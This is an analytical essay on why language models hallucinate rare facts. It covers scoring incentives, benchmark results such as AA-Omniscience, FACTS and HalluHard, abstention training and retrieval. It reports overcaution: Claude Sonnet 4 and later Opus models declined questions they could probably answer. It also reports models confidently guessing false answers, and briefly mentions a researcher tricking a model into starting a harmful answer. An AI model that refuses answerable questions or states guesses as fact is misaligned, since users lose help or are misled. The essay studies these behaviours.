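Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, argues that new scoring rules would not be enough. Working out whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing, and Xing thinks the business incentives of consumer AI favour quick, confident replies. The consistency check, for example, requires two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary reply requires one answer.

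It is mathematically certain that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but how much this contributes to hallucination is uncertain. None of these papers compares similar models trained under different scoring rules. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own post-training, however the public tests are scored. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in whether the fault lies with shared tests or with each company's choices.

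### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as a proof that hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the counterexample of a simple program that would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor assistant. The program answers what it can using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

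Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli reached the opposite conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) with an argument from the theory of computation. They list all the models of some kind as M1, M2, M3 and so on, number all possible questions, and define the "true" answer to question n as an answer that none of the first n models gives. The first model is then wrong on every question, the second on every question from number 2 onwards, and so on, so each model is wrong infinitely often. More training can't help, because the improved model is already in the list.

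The proof is valid, but it has little to do with rare facts. It defines the true answers so that the models get them wrong, whereas the founding year of Eliot, Maine, doesn't depend on any model's output. A table can hold any finite set of facts. The proof also counts any response other than the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so it doesn't conflict with the counterexample of the database and calculator.

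Suzuki, He and colleagues reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. If each question has a fixed probability of being asked, a finite set of questions accounts for almost everything people ask, and enlarging that set makes all the other questions together as improbable as we like. The paper proves that, with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can become arbitrarily small even though infinitely many errors remain.

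The amount of data needed depends on the tail of the distribution of facts. Under a power law with α = 0.24, the missing mass shrinks towards zero, as this reply requires, but cutting it to a tenth takes about 147,000 times as much text. A model can avoid the errors without more text by abstaining on questions about facts missing from its training data, provided it can tell which questions those are.

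## Do current models admit what they do not know?

A few current models decline most of the questions they can't answer, but several of the most knowledgeable still guess on about half of them.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, the test that defines the hallucination rate used here. Jackson and colleagues, of the testing company Artificial Analysis, built it with a software agent that turns statements in authoritative sources into questions with short, exact answers. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The agent also rewrites ambiguous questions. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by asking which Privy Council case did so in 2020.

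Models answer without search or documents and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model that declined every question would score zero. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero.

Among open models, larger ones were more accurate but not consistently better at declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues reported at the launch that Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51% and therefore outscored versions of Kimi K2 with about a trillion parameters.

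Part of the reason may be how the rate is calculated. The invented model described earlier gets 600 questions right, gets 300 wrong and declines 100. If it learns the answers to 50 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 300 errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 75% to 86% because the denominator shrinks from 400 to 350. A larger model can therefore have a higher hallucination rate without giving more false answers, so the wrong-answer share is a better guide to the risk for users.

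In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hardly changed. Correcting faulty questions may explain some of Argon's drop. A model that seldom guesses makes few errors of its own, so a few questions with wrong official answers can account for much of its hallucination rate.

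### How much of the improvement is knowledge?

The old version covers a longer period, so it is better for tracking progress. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Those for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The drop in its successor's hallucination rate comes from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

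| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 50% | 15% | 8% |

OpenAI and Google both cut the share of wrong answers by 30 percentage points or more within about a year, but in different ways. The fall can be split into two parts that add up to the whole change. The part from more correct answers is the rise in accuracy times the average of the old and new hallucination rates. The part from fewer guesses is the fall in the hallucination rate times the average share of questions not answered correctly.

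From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, higher accuracy cut the rate of wrong answers on this test by about 16 points, and abstaining more often instead of guessing cut it by about 15. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, the improvement came entirely from abstaining more often, which cut the rate by about 35 points. Accuracy fell slightly, which on its own would have raised the rate by 1 or 2 points.

This calculation is somewhat unfair to Google, because a model that declines more often also withholds some answers it would have got right. Argon may have learned as many facts as Gemini 3.1 Pro, or more, and still have a lower accuracy. But even if withheld answers account for the whole 5-point difference in accuracy, Argon avoided about three false answers for each correct one it withheld.

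The next table gives results on version 1.1. The figures for the Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from its current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Where Artificial Analysis published only two of the three quantities, the third is calculated from them.

| Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
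|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 4–5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly but gives about six times as many false answers as Argon, which answers far fewer correctly. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer false answers, because it has fewer questions left to get wrong.

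No model in the table combines the highest accuracy with the lowest hallucination rate. A model that did would answer 79% of the questions correctly and about 0.8% incorrectly. That would meet the 1% standard set at the start, even though these questions are harder than most people ask. One model may not be able to reach both figures, since a model that declined as readily as Argon would probably also decline some questions that Fable 5.2 answers correctly.

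Hallucination rates can also depend on the reasoning setting. Carbon's is 11% at high but only 4% at medium, according to Artificial Analysis. More reasoning may lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have declined. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. It presumably can answer very few of the questions correctly, but even a small model can decline to answer.

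### Training matters more than size

A second measurement comes from Li's tiered questions. For the three hardest tiers, Li calculated what share of the models' wrong answers and refusals were wrong answers.

| Models | Share of missed questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
| Smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% |
| Claude models | 3–28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
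| Small GPT-5 models (nano and mini) | 3–4% |

Size does not determine how often a model declines questions it can't answer, because the rate does not rise or fall steadily from small models to large ones. GPT-4.1 was among the models that recalled the most facts in Li's test, and it almost never declined a question. The small GPT-5 models recall far fewer facts and declined nearly every question they couldn't answer, while the small Gemma models, which also recall few facts, guessed on nearly every question they couldn't answer.

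Models from the same company often guess at similar rates, but the rate can change from one release to the next. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guessed on almost everything, while GPT-5 mini guessed on almost nothing. GPT-5.5 then guessed on about 90% of the questions it missed in the hardest tier. Changes this large in both directions, within about a year, are much more likely to come from post-training than from parameter count.

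The rates also depend on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed on 10% of missed questions in Li's test but on about 50% in AA-Omniscience. Wording may explain some of the gap, because Li's questions about computer scientists end by inviting the model to say if it doesn't know the person. Most real conversations include no such reminder, so a model with a low rate on either test may guess more often in ordinary use.

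### How a model can tell what it knows

Abstention works only if something inside the model distinguishes facts it has stored from facts it has not. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler components called features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

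The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model recalled at least two facts about it, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some features were active mainly on known entities and others mainly on unknown ones.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers increased or reduced their activity. When they strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat version of the model refused to answer questions about entities it knew. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it invented facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found the features in the base model, before it was trained as an assistant. This suggests that pretraining already produces a signal of familiarity and that post-training teaches the model to act on it.

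Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, but a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress the refusal. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model therefore answers "basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

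This mechanism can fail because it responds to the name more than to the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model could not recall one he had written. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features, the model responded that it could not confidently name a paper.

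A model may recognise a famous bridge and guess its opening year, but it would be more likely to decline if the bridge were completely unfamiliar. If so, the risk of a false answer should be highest for half-familiar subjects rather than the most obscure ones.

Claude Fable 5's results on Li's questions fit this prediction. Based on the figures in the first section, it guessed on about 56% of the questions it missed in tier 5, 38% in tier 6 and 25% in tier 7. It was therefore more likely to decline a question it couldn't answer when the subject was more obscure. However, the tier 5 figure is based on fewer than 20 missed questions. GPT-5.5 shows no such pattern, and guessed on at least 80% of the questions it missed in all three tiers. It may have a similar internal signal that its training didn't teach it to use.

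Ferrando and colleagues excluded entities about which a model knew only a little, so the cases where a signal based on names should be least reliable remain largely untested. A better signal would have to respond to each fact. Some of this information is available in a model's internal activity. In the hidden-knowledge experiments, classifiers trained on that activity judged individual answers, though they still made mistakes.

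### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can train models to use these signals through reinforcement learning. The usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, encourages guessing just as accuracy scores do.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with three rewards: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. The model produces several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If one attempt at a birthday is "I don't know" and the rest are false, "I don't know" gets the highest reward and becomes more likely. If some attempts are correct, those become more likely instead. Across four benchmarks, the method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and improved a combined measure of truthfulness by 21.1%. The gains held with and without retrieved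 documents.

These rewards set a fixed threshold of 50% confidence, which is too low for a question about a drug dose and perhaps too high for a pub quiz. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a threshold in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, called RLCR, has the model give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected penalty is smallest when q equals p, and the expected reward is then p². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. With a 30% chance of being right, for example, an honest model expects 0.09 points, while one that claims 90% confidence expects to lose 0.27.

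On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, ordinary reinforcement learning left an average gap of about 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. RLCR reduced this gap to about 3 points, while accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary method's. Calibration also improved, though by less, on types of questions not in the training data.

Both papers used models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither focused on the rarest facts. They show that the choice of reward can change how often a model guesses, but not how well this effect extends to half-familiar names. Argon's results are better evidence that a leading model can learn to abstain on hard questions about many subjects, but they don't show which training method was responsible.

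Public tests are also beginning to reward abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an overall index in October that gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to a low hallucination rate. This partly answers the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that popular tests encourage guessing, because developers can now raise a model's score on a prominent leaderboard by teaching it to decline to answer.

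### What abstention costs

Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest warning that a model may decline too often. It declined 85% of Li's tier 5 questions, against 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. If the newer model knows at least as much, it declined many questions it could have answered correctly. Li considers this likely but points out that the older model's answers don't prove it.

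Accuracy also fell across later Claude Opus models, from 73.5% for Opus 4.6 to 61.9% for Opus 4.8, as refusals became more common. When Li applied a mild penalty for wrong answers, the ranking of the models largely reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower with thinking turned on, which Li attributes mainly to greater caution.

Kalai and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers a model withholds by declining to answer. The model originally declined about 63% of SimpleQA questions and answered 16.0% correctly. When told to guess, it answered 21.8% correctly. If it still got the original 16.0% right, its guesses were right on only about 9% of the questions it had declined, and some of those were probably luck. By declining, this model withheld about one correct answer for every ten false ones it avoided.

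That is a good trade for most purposes, but someone who can easily check an answer may prefer a guess with a 9% chance of being right to no answer, because it gives them something to look up. A model trained as in RLCR could serve both kinds of user by giving its best guess and saying how likely it is to be right. Under the definition used here, such an answer would not count as confidently wrong.

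A model that declined to give facts it could recall reliably would lose many more correct answers. The same experiment on Sonnet 4 would show whether this explains its low score. Until that is done, the drop in accuracy between the two Sonnet models gives only a rough idea of how many facts a cautious model might decline to give even though it could recall them.

### Abstention in long answers

Every question in these tests calls for one fact. People also ask models for biographies, legal summaries and literature reviews, each of which may contain dozens of facts. A model can then admit ignorance about some details while stating others, or leave out what it doesn't know.

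Long answers should be easier to get right when a model leaves things out, because it chooses which facts to include. GPT-5.4 left facts out in *Beyond Questions*, but about a quarter of its statements about the least documented subjects were still wrong. If errors were independent, a passage of ten such statements would be entirely correct only about 6% of the time.

Long answers may also make the half-familiar problem worse. By the time a model reaches a date, it has already written several sentences about the subject, and a sentence that begins "She was born in" needs a place or a year. In one of the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers tricked the model into starting a harmful answer, and it refused only after completing a grammatical sentence. The need to finish a sentence could similarly lead a model to state a fact despite being uncertain about it, though that experiment didn't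 test this.

Even a low error rate per fact can make errors likely in long answers. A model that was wrong on 2% of individual facts, as Argon was on AA-Omniscience, would make at least one error in about 18% of answers containing ten facts and 64% of those containing fifty. The error rate per fact could be lower when the model chooses which facts to include, or higher when the instructions don't tell it to answer only if confident. *HalluHard*, a 2026 benchmark, found that false claims remained common in multi-turn conversations, but it predates Argon and Carbon. It is still unknown whether their restraint on short questions extends to long answers.

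## How much of the tail does retrieval take care of?

Declining to answer avoids a false statement but leaves the user without the fact, which retrieval can supply from a document. Retrieval already removes most errors on short questions whose answers are on a public web page. It works less well when finding the answer takes several steps or when a reply contains many claims, and it can't help if the model never searches.

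### From question to page

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with a search tool for the founding year of Eliot, Maine.

1. The model either answers from its weights or decides to search.
2. If it searches, it writes a query, such as "Eliot Maine founded".
3. The search engine compares the query with an index that it built in advance, and ranks the matching pages. Some engines match words. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that a page with the word "incorporated" can match a query with the word "founded".
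4. The system adds the highest-ranked passages to the text that the model is continuing.
5. The model answers from those passages or searches again.

One good page can replace hundreds of exposures because the model doesn't have to learn anything from it. In training, each statement of a fact changes the weights slightly, and the change fades as the model trains on other text. With retrieval, the statement is in the model's input when it answers, so the model only has to find "1810" in the passage and copy it, a general skill that works for any town.

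A document store is much like Hutter's lookup table, which fails only on new items. The table is a poor model of deep learning, but it describes a perfect search engine fairly well. In the earlier invented world of ten million facts, with α at 0.24, every fact appears at least twice, but only about 440,000 appear at least 100 times. A model that needs 100 exposures to learn a fact could learn only those 440,000, while a perfect search engine could find all ten million in the same text.

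The store has a frontier too. If the list of facts has no end, the share of questions with no page in the store falls as R^(-α/(1+α)), where R is the amount of text in the store. The exponent is the same as the earlier one for data, so halving the share takes 36 times as much text. Retrieval therefore covers much rarer facts than training does to begin with, but its coverage grows just as slowly as text is added. However, developers can add pages to the store without retraining the model, which they can't do with the lookup tables inside some recent models.

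### Early results

Mallen and colleagues tested retrieval on PopQA, their set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects, where larger models had gained least. On popular subjects it could make the answers worse, because a misleading passage can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

In 2024, Shao and colleagues built a very large document store called MassiveDS and found that scores rose as the store grew. They also varied model size and the amount of pretraining, and showed that models with retrieval scored higher for the same amount of computation. Developers can therefore scale the store as well as parameters and training text, which raises the question of how to divide text between the store and the training set.

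### Dividing text between the weights and a store

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models document stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection. For each question, the system fetched five passages. The researchers fitted the results on nine benchmarks with a formula that, apart from units, is

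loss = loss without retrieval − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, R is the number of tokens in the retrieval store, and the other letters are constants. On seven of the nine benchmarks, retrieval reduced the loss more for smaller models and for models with less training text per parameter. We would expect this if retrieved pages and knowledge stored in the parameters can substitute for each other.

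On most of the multiple-choice tests, however, larger and better-trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. A retrieved passage raises the probability of the right answer most in a small model, but it may also raise the probability of the wrong options. Larger models seem better at using the passage to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. A small model with a search engine therefore does not fully replace a large one.

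The benefit also came early. A store with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed, and making it up to 20 times larger added little. This result is a poor guide to rare facts, because most of the benchmarks test school science, common sense or reasoning, and many web pages can help with those. Each store was also a random sample of the collection. If a store holds a fraction f of all pages, and m pages state a fact, the chance that the store has at least one of them is

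1 − (1 − f)^m

A store with 1% of the pages would have a 63% chance of covering a fact stated on 100 pages, but only a 1% chance of covering one stated on a single page. As the store grows, coverage of common facts levels off early, while coverage of the rarest facts keeps growing almost in proportion to its size. So a store meant for the long tail should be as complete as possible, however small the model is.

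The researchers also built stores from text that the models had already trained on. These gave 72–92% of the gain from new text, which fits the evidence that models store facts they can't easily recall. It also means a developer doesn't have to keep text out of training to make it useful for retrieval. But the models were hundreds of times smaller than the largest current ones, and the formula's errors grew when the researchers applied it to a model size they hadn't used to fit it.

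### Short questions with a search engine

Search has nearly solved one popular test of obscure facts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions contain errors, so there is little left to gain. Without search, GPT-5 got 49% right in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. The two settings were not identical, but search appears to have corrected about nine-tenths of the answers GPT-5 had missed, far more than any single increase in model size has achieved.

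Google's FACTS tests are harder. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models one set of questions to answer from their weights and another to answer with the same search engine. The questions without search cover things people look up, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Five open models had already failed every one of these questions. The table shows the percentages of questions that four models answered correctly and incorrectly. The models refused to answer nearly all the rest.

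| Model | Without search, correct / wrong | With search (other questions), correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 / 22 | 84 / 12 |
| GPT-5 | 56 / 31 | 78 / 13 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31 / 55 | 73 / 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 / 16 | 68 / 10 |

The columns use different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of search. Comparing models within a column is more informative. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-5 mini by 40 points when neither used search, but by only 10 points when both did. A small model can apparently look up most of the facts it hasn't stored.

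For one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, we can compare results with and without search on the same questions. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that the model had answered correctly without searching, so its score without search on the remaining questions was zero by design. With search, it got 60% of them right and about 18% wrong. Without search, it would probably have got only a few right on a second try.

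Search helps less when the question doesn't name the thing to look up. About half of the search questions describe an obscure subject instead of naming it. For example, to say in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave a special designation to a drug identified by a database number, the model must first find the drug's name. On an early version of these questions, Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

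Newer models search better. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the error rate fell by 55% on the search test between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35% on the test without search. Gemini 3 Pro made about 3.4 searches per question, slightly fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and fewer than most of the other models, so more frequent searching doesn't explain the improvement.

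Even so, all four models in the table gave wrong answers to roughly 10% or more of the search questions, when the standard set at the start was 1%. The questions are harder than most that people ask, which raises the error rates. But three people checked each question and kept it only if the answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change. This lowers the error rates, because it removed many of the cases in which sources conflict, two people share a name or a page is out of date.

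### Long answers with citations

People who use search for work often need more than one fact. *HalluHard* consists of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then picks out individual claims, finds the cited documents and reads their full text, including PDF files.

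A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source is wrong or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so these rates aren't comparable with the shares of wrong answers on short questions. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and marks the response as a whole. The table shows the percentage of hallucinations for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

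| Subject | GPT-5.2 with thinking, without / with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without / with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 34 / 36 | 45 / 33 |
| Research questions | 75 / 53 | 84 / 30 |
| Medical guidelines | 74 / 49 | 86 / 29 |
| Programming | 32 / 16 | 26 / 29 |
| Average | 54 / 38 | 60 / 30 |

Search cut the average hallucination rate by about a third for GPT-5.2 and by half for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models did slightly worse with search in one subject, but neither increase is good evidence that search does harm. A rise of two points means little, because changing only how much GPT-5.2 reasoned moved its rate on legal questions between 26% and 46%, with no consistent trend.

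The legal results still matter because search helped least there, leaving about a third of each model's claims unsupported. Most of the legal questions come from a 2025 study of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, so they resemble the work those tools are meant to do. A lawyer using either model would have to read every cited case.

On research questions, the paper separates bad references from claims that the reference doesn't support. With search, bad references fell from 28% to 6% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Unsupported content fell from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2, a much smaller proportional drop, and from 84% to 30% for Claude. Search is very good at establishing that a paper exists but less good at getting the details right, partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

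Other pages often repeat a paper's title, but its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. One model cited a real paper, SimpleQA, for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

Errors also carry over from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, because the model's earlier text, including its mistakes, stays in its input even after a new search.

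Some of the remaining hallucinations may be errors by the judge, which agreed with two human reviewers on 88% of its decisions about content in a check of only about 120 claims. The reviewers agreed with each other on 93%. Both models also date from late 2025, and newer ones may follow sources more closely. But a rate of 30% is so high that neither the judge's errors nor the models' age is likely to explain most of it.

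### Where a search can fail

For retrieval to produce a correct answer, the model must search, a page must exist, the search engine must rank it near the top, the page must be accurate and about the right subject, and the model must read it correctly. If each of these five conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, retrieval produces a correct answer only 77% of the time. For that figure to reach 99%, each condition would have to hold 99.8% of the time.

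Rare facts strain the first two most. A founding year may appear on one page of a town's website, under a heading that the query doesn't match, while dozens of travel pages repeat the town's name. For one part of the FACTS search test, people deliberately wrote questions whose answers don't appear on the first page of results. A model can make up for a poor ranking by rewording its query or following links, but it first has to detect that the initial results didn't help.

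Shared names cause errors in search as well as in what a model recalls from its weights. A search for the author of *Choke* will mostly return pages about Chuck Palahniuk's famous novel, and may miss the 1996 book by Stuart Woods unless the query includes the year. Researchers who share a name also get confused with each other. Li's catalogue credited three scientists with the work of a namesake, and a model that looked them up there would have repeated the mistake and cited the catalogue as its source.

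When sources are wrong, rarity makes the error harder to catch. If one of a thousand pages gives the wrong year for the Battle of Hastings, the others contradict it. If the only page about a small museum has a typo, the model has nothing to compare it with. When a few pages disagree, the majority answer may still be wrong, because some pages may have copied from others. A model could report the disagreement, but it is more likely to pick one answer when the user asks for a single year.

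Models make mistakes even when they are given the right document. In another FACTS test, models wrote long answers using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens, with no search involved. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, passing on 74% of its responses, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 passed on 69–70%. OpenAI's o3 passed on only 36%, although it was among the better models on the search test. Because one bad sentence can make a long response fail, the error rate for a single fact should be much lower than these results suggest.

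### Knowing when to search

A model has to decide to search before retrieval can help, so retrieval depends on how well the model recognizes what it doesn't know. Take the invented model from the first section, which answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and declines 100. If it searches only when it would otherwise have declined, search can add at most 100 correct answers. The model is still wrong on 300 questions, or 30%, because it didn't recognize that it might be wrong on them and so didn't search.

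If the model searches for all 1,000 questions and search gives the right answer to 95% of them, it gets at most 50 wrong. Some of those will be questions it would have answered correctly from its weights, as happened with popular subjects in PopQA. The model does best if it searches whenever the page it would find is more reliable than its memory, but it can do that only if it can judge how reliable its memory is.

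This judgement is likely to fail on half-familiar subjects. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented things and some about real but little-known ones, including artworks in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline questions about the invented artworks and papers but to guess about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure subject leaves just enough of a trace in the training text to prompt a guess.

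That experiment measured whether models declined to answer, not whether they searched. If the same signal controls both, a model will search for things it has never heard of, which may not exist, and fail to search for obscure things that do exist. Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal signal would produce this pattern, because it depends more on whether the name is familiar than on whether the model knows the particular fact. GPT-5.2 declined more often with thinking than without, especially on little-known subjects, so reasoning before answering may also help models decide when to search. DeepSeek's models, however, showed the opposite trend.

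A developer can set a fixed rule for when to search, rather than relying on the model's confidence. For example, the system could search for every date, citation and legal rule, or for every subject whose Wikipedia page has few visitors. Such a rule would catch many confident errors that a confidence-based search would miss. It would also trigger many unnecessary searches, so the developer would have to decide whether those matter.

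### Can an agent afford to check everything?

An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, could look up each claim it writes and remove any it can't support. Fan and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this. They consider badly supported citations easier to fix than guesses about little-known facts, because more computation and better reading of sources can reduce the number of bad citations.

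Their own judge could run up to five rounds of search for each claim. Checking ten responses, which contained about 120 claims in total, cost 11 cents in search fees, or about a tenth of a cent per claim, plus the cost of running the model that read the results. Two people who checked the same number of claims by hand needed about ten hours.

A cent per response is trivial for a lawyer or a doctor, whose time costs far more, but a free chatbot service that gave a billion such answers a day would pay about $11 million a day for the searches alone. Its users would also have to wait for several rounds of searching and reading, and quick replies have commercial appeal, as Wei Xing pointed out.

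Both sides can be right about different products. Most answers contain few rare facts, and a chatbot doesn't need to look up the capital of Norway. Checking only the doubtful claims would cut the cost greatly, but that again requires a way to identify them. Prices may also fall enough that the argument matters less.

Checking has limits besides money. A checker that disagrees with people on 12% of claims can't by itself bring the error rate below 1%. For the rarest facts, the checker may find only the page that the agent used, so it would confirm any mistake on that page.

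### New facts and unpublished facts

A fact that people first write down after a model's training ends doesn't appear in its training data, so a larger model trained on the same text would be no more likely to know it. Search can find the fact as soon as the search engine indexes a page that contains it. For recent facts, retrieval is therefore the only method that works until the next model arrives.

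Recent facts also make it hard for a model to decide when to search. A model with no information about a new museum has some reason to look it up, but one trained on last year's benefit rates may confidently give the outdated figures. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and describes the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Others gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Outdated answers can come from old web pages as well as from the model's weights, so a system also has to check the date of what it finds.

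The tail is never complete, because towns open museums, courts publish rulings and researchers post papers every day, and most of these appear on only a handful of pages at first. Fan and colleagues regard little-known facts as an inherently difficult problem for this reason. A search engine can keep up by indexing the new pages, whereas a model would need repeated training in which each new fact appeared often enough to learn.

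Other facts never appear on any public page. Some are written down privately, such as the year a company bought its warehouse. Retrieval can find these if the owner connects the system to the right files, and it suits them better than training does because the owner can withdraw access later. Others exist only in someone's memory or were never recorded, such as what a shopkeeper charged for bread on a particular day in 1810. More parameters, more training text and better search engines don't help with those.

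A search that finds nothing is a useful warning that the model may not know the answer, but models don't always decline to answer when this happens. Of the questions Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer correctly on the FACTS search test, it answered about 73% wrongly and declined the rest. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the share answered wrongly was about 37%. When no document contains a fact, accuracy is close to zero apart from lucky guesses. By the identity in the first section, the hallucination rate then equals the share of missed questions that the model answers wrongly, and only abstention can reduce it.

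## How far could scaling move the frontier by the early 2030s?

Search helps with facts that are on a page it can find, but many of a model's answers still depend on its own knowledge, and so does whether it searches at all. Estimates of how much that knowledge could grow by the early 2030s depend on assumptions about model size, training text and the tail exponent. Earlier forecasts about hallucination have a poor record, and most didn't state such assumptions.

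### Forecasts that the problem would soon go away

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025, but they were not. When Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in November 2025, only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. The questions were hard and the models had no search tool, but an error rate of 40% or more is still far too high to fit Suleyman's prediction.

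Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more careful. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*, reports his exchange that June with Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist worried about made-up ingredients in AI-generated recipes. Altman expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half to two years, and said people would no longer talk about it by then. The prediction that people would stop talking about it clearly failed, since Axios ran *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) exactly two years later. The predicted improvement is harder to judge because Altman gave no number. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, still got 44% of SimpleQA questions wrong without search, but it scored 95% with search and thinking.

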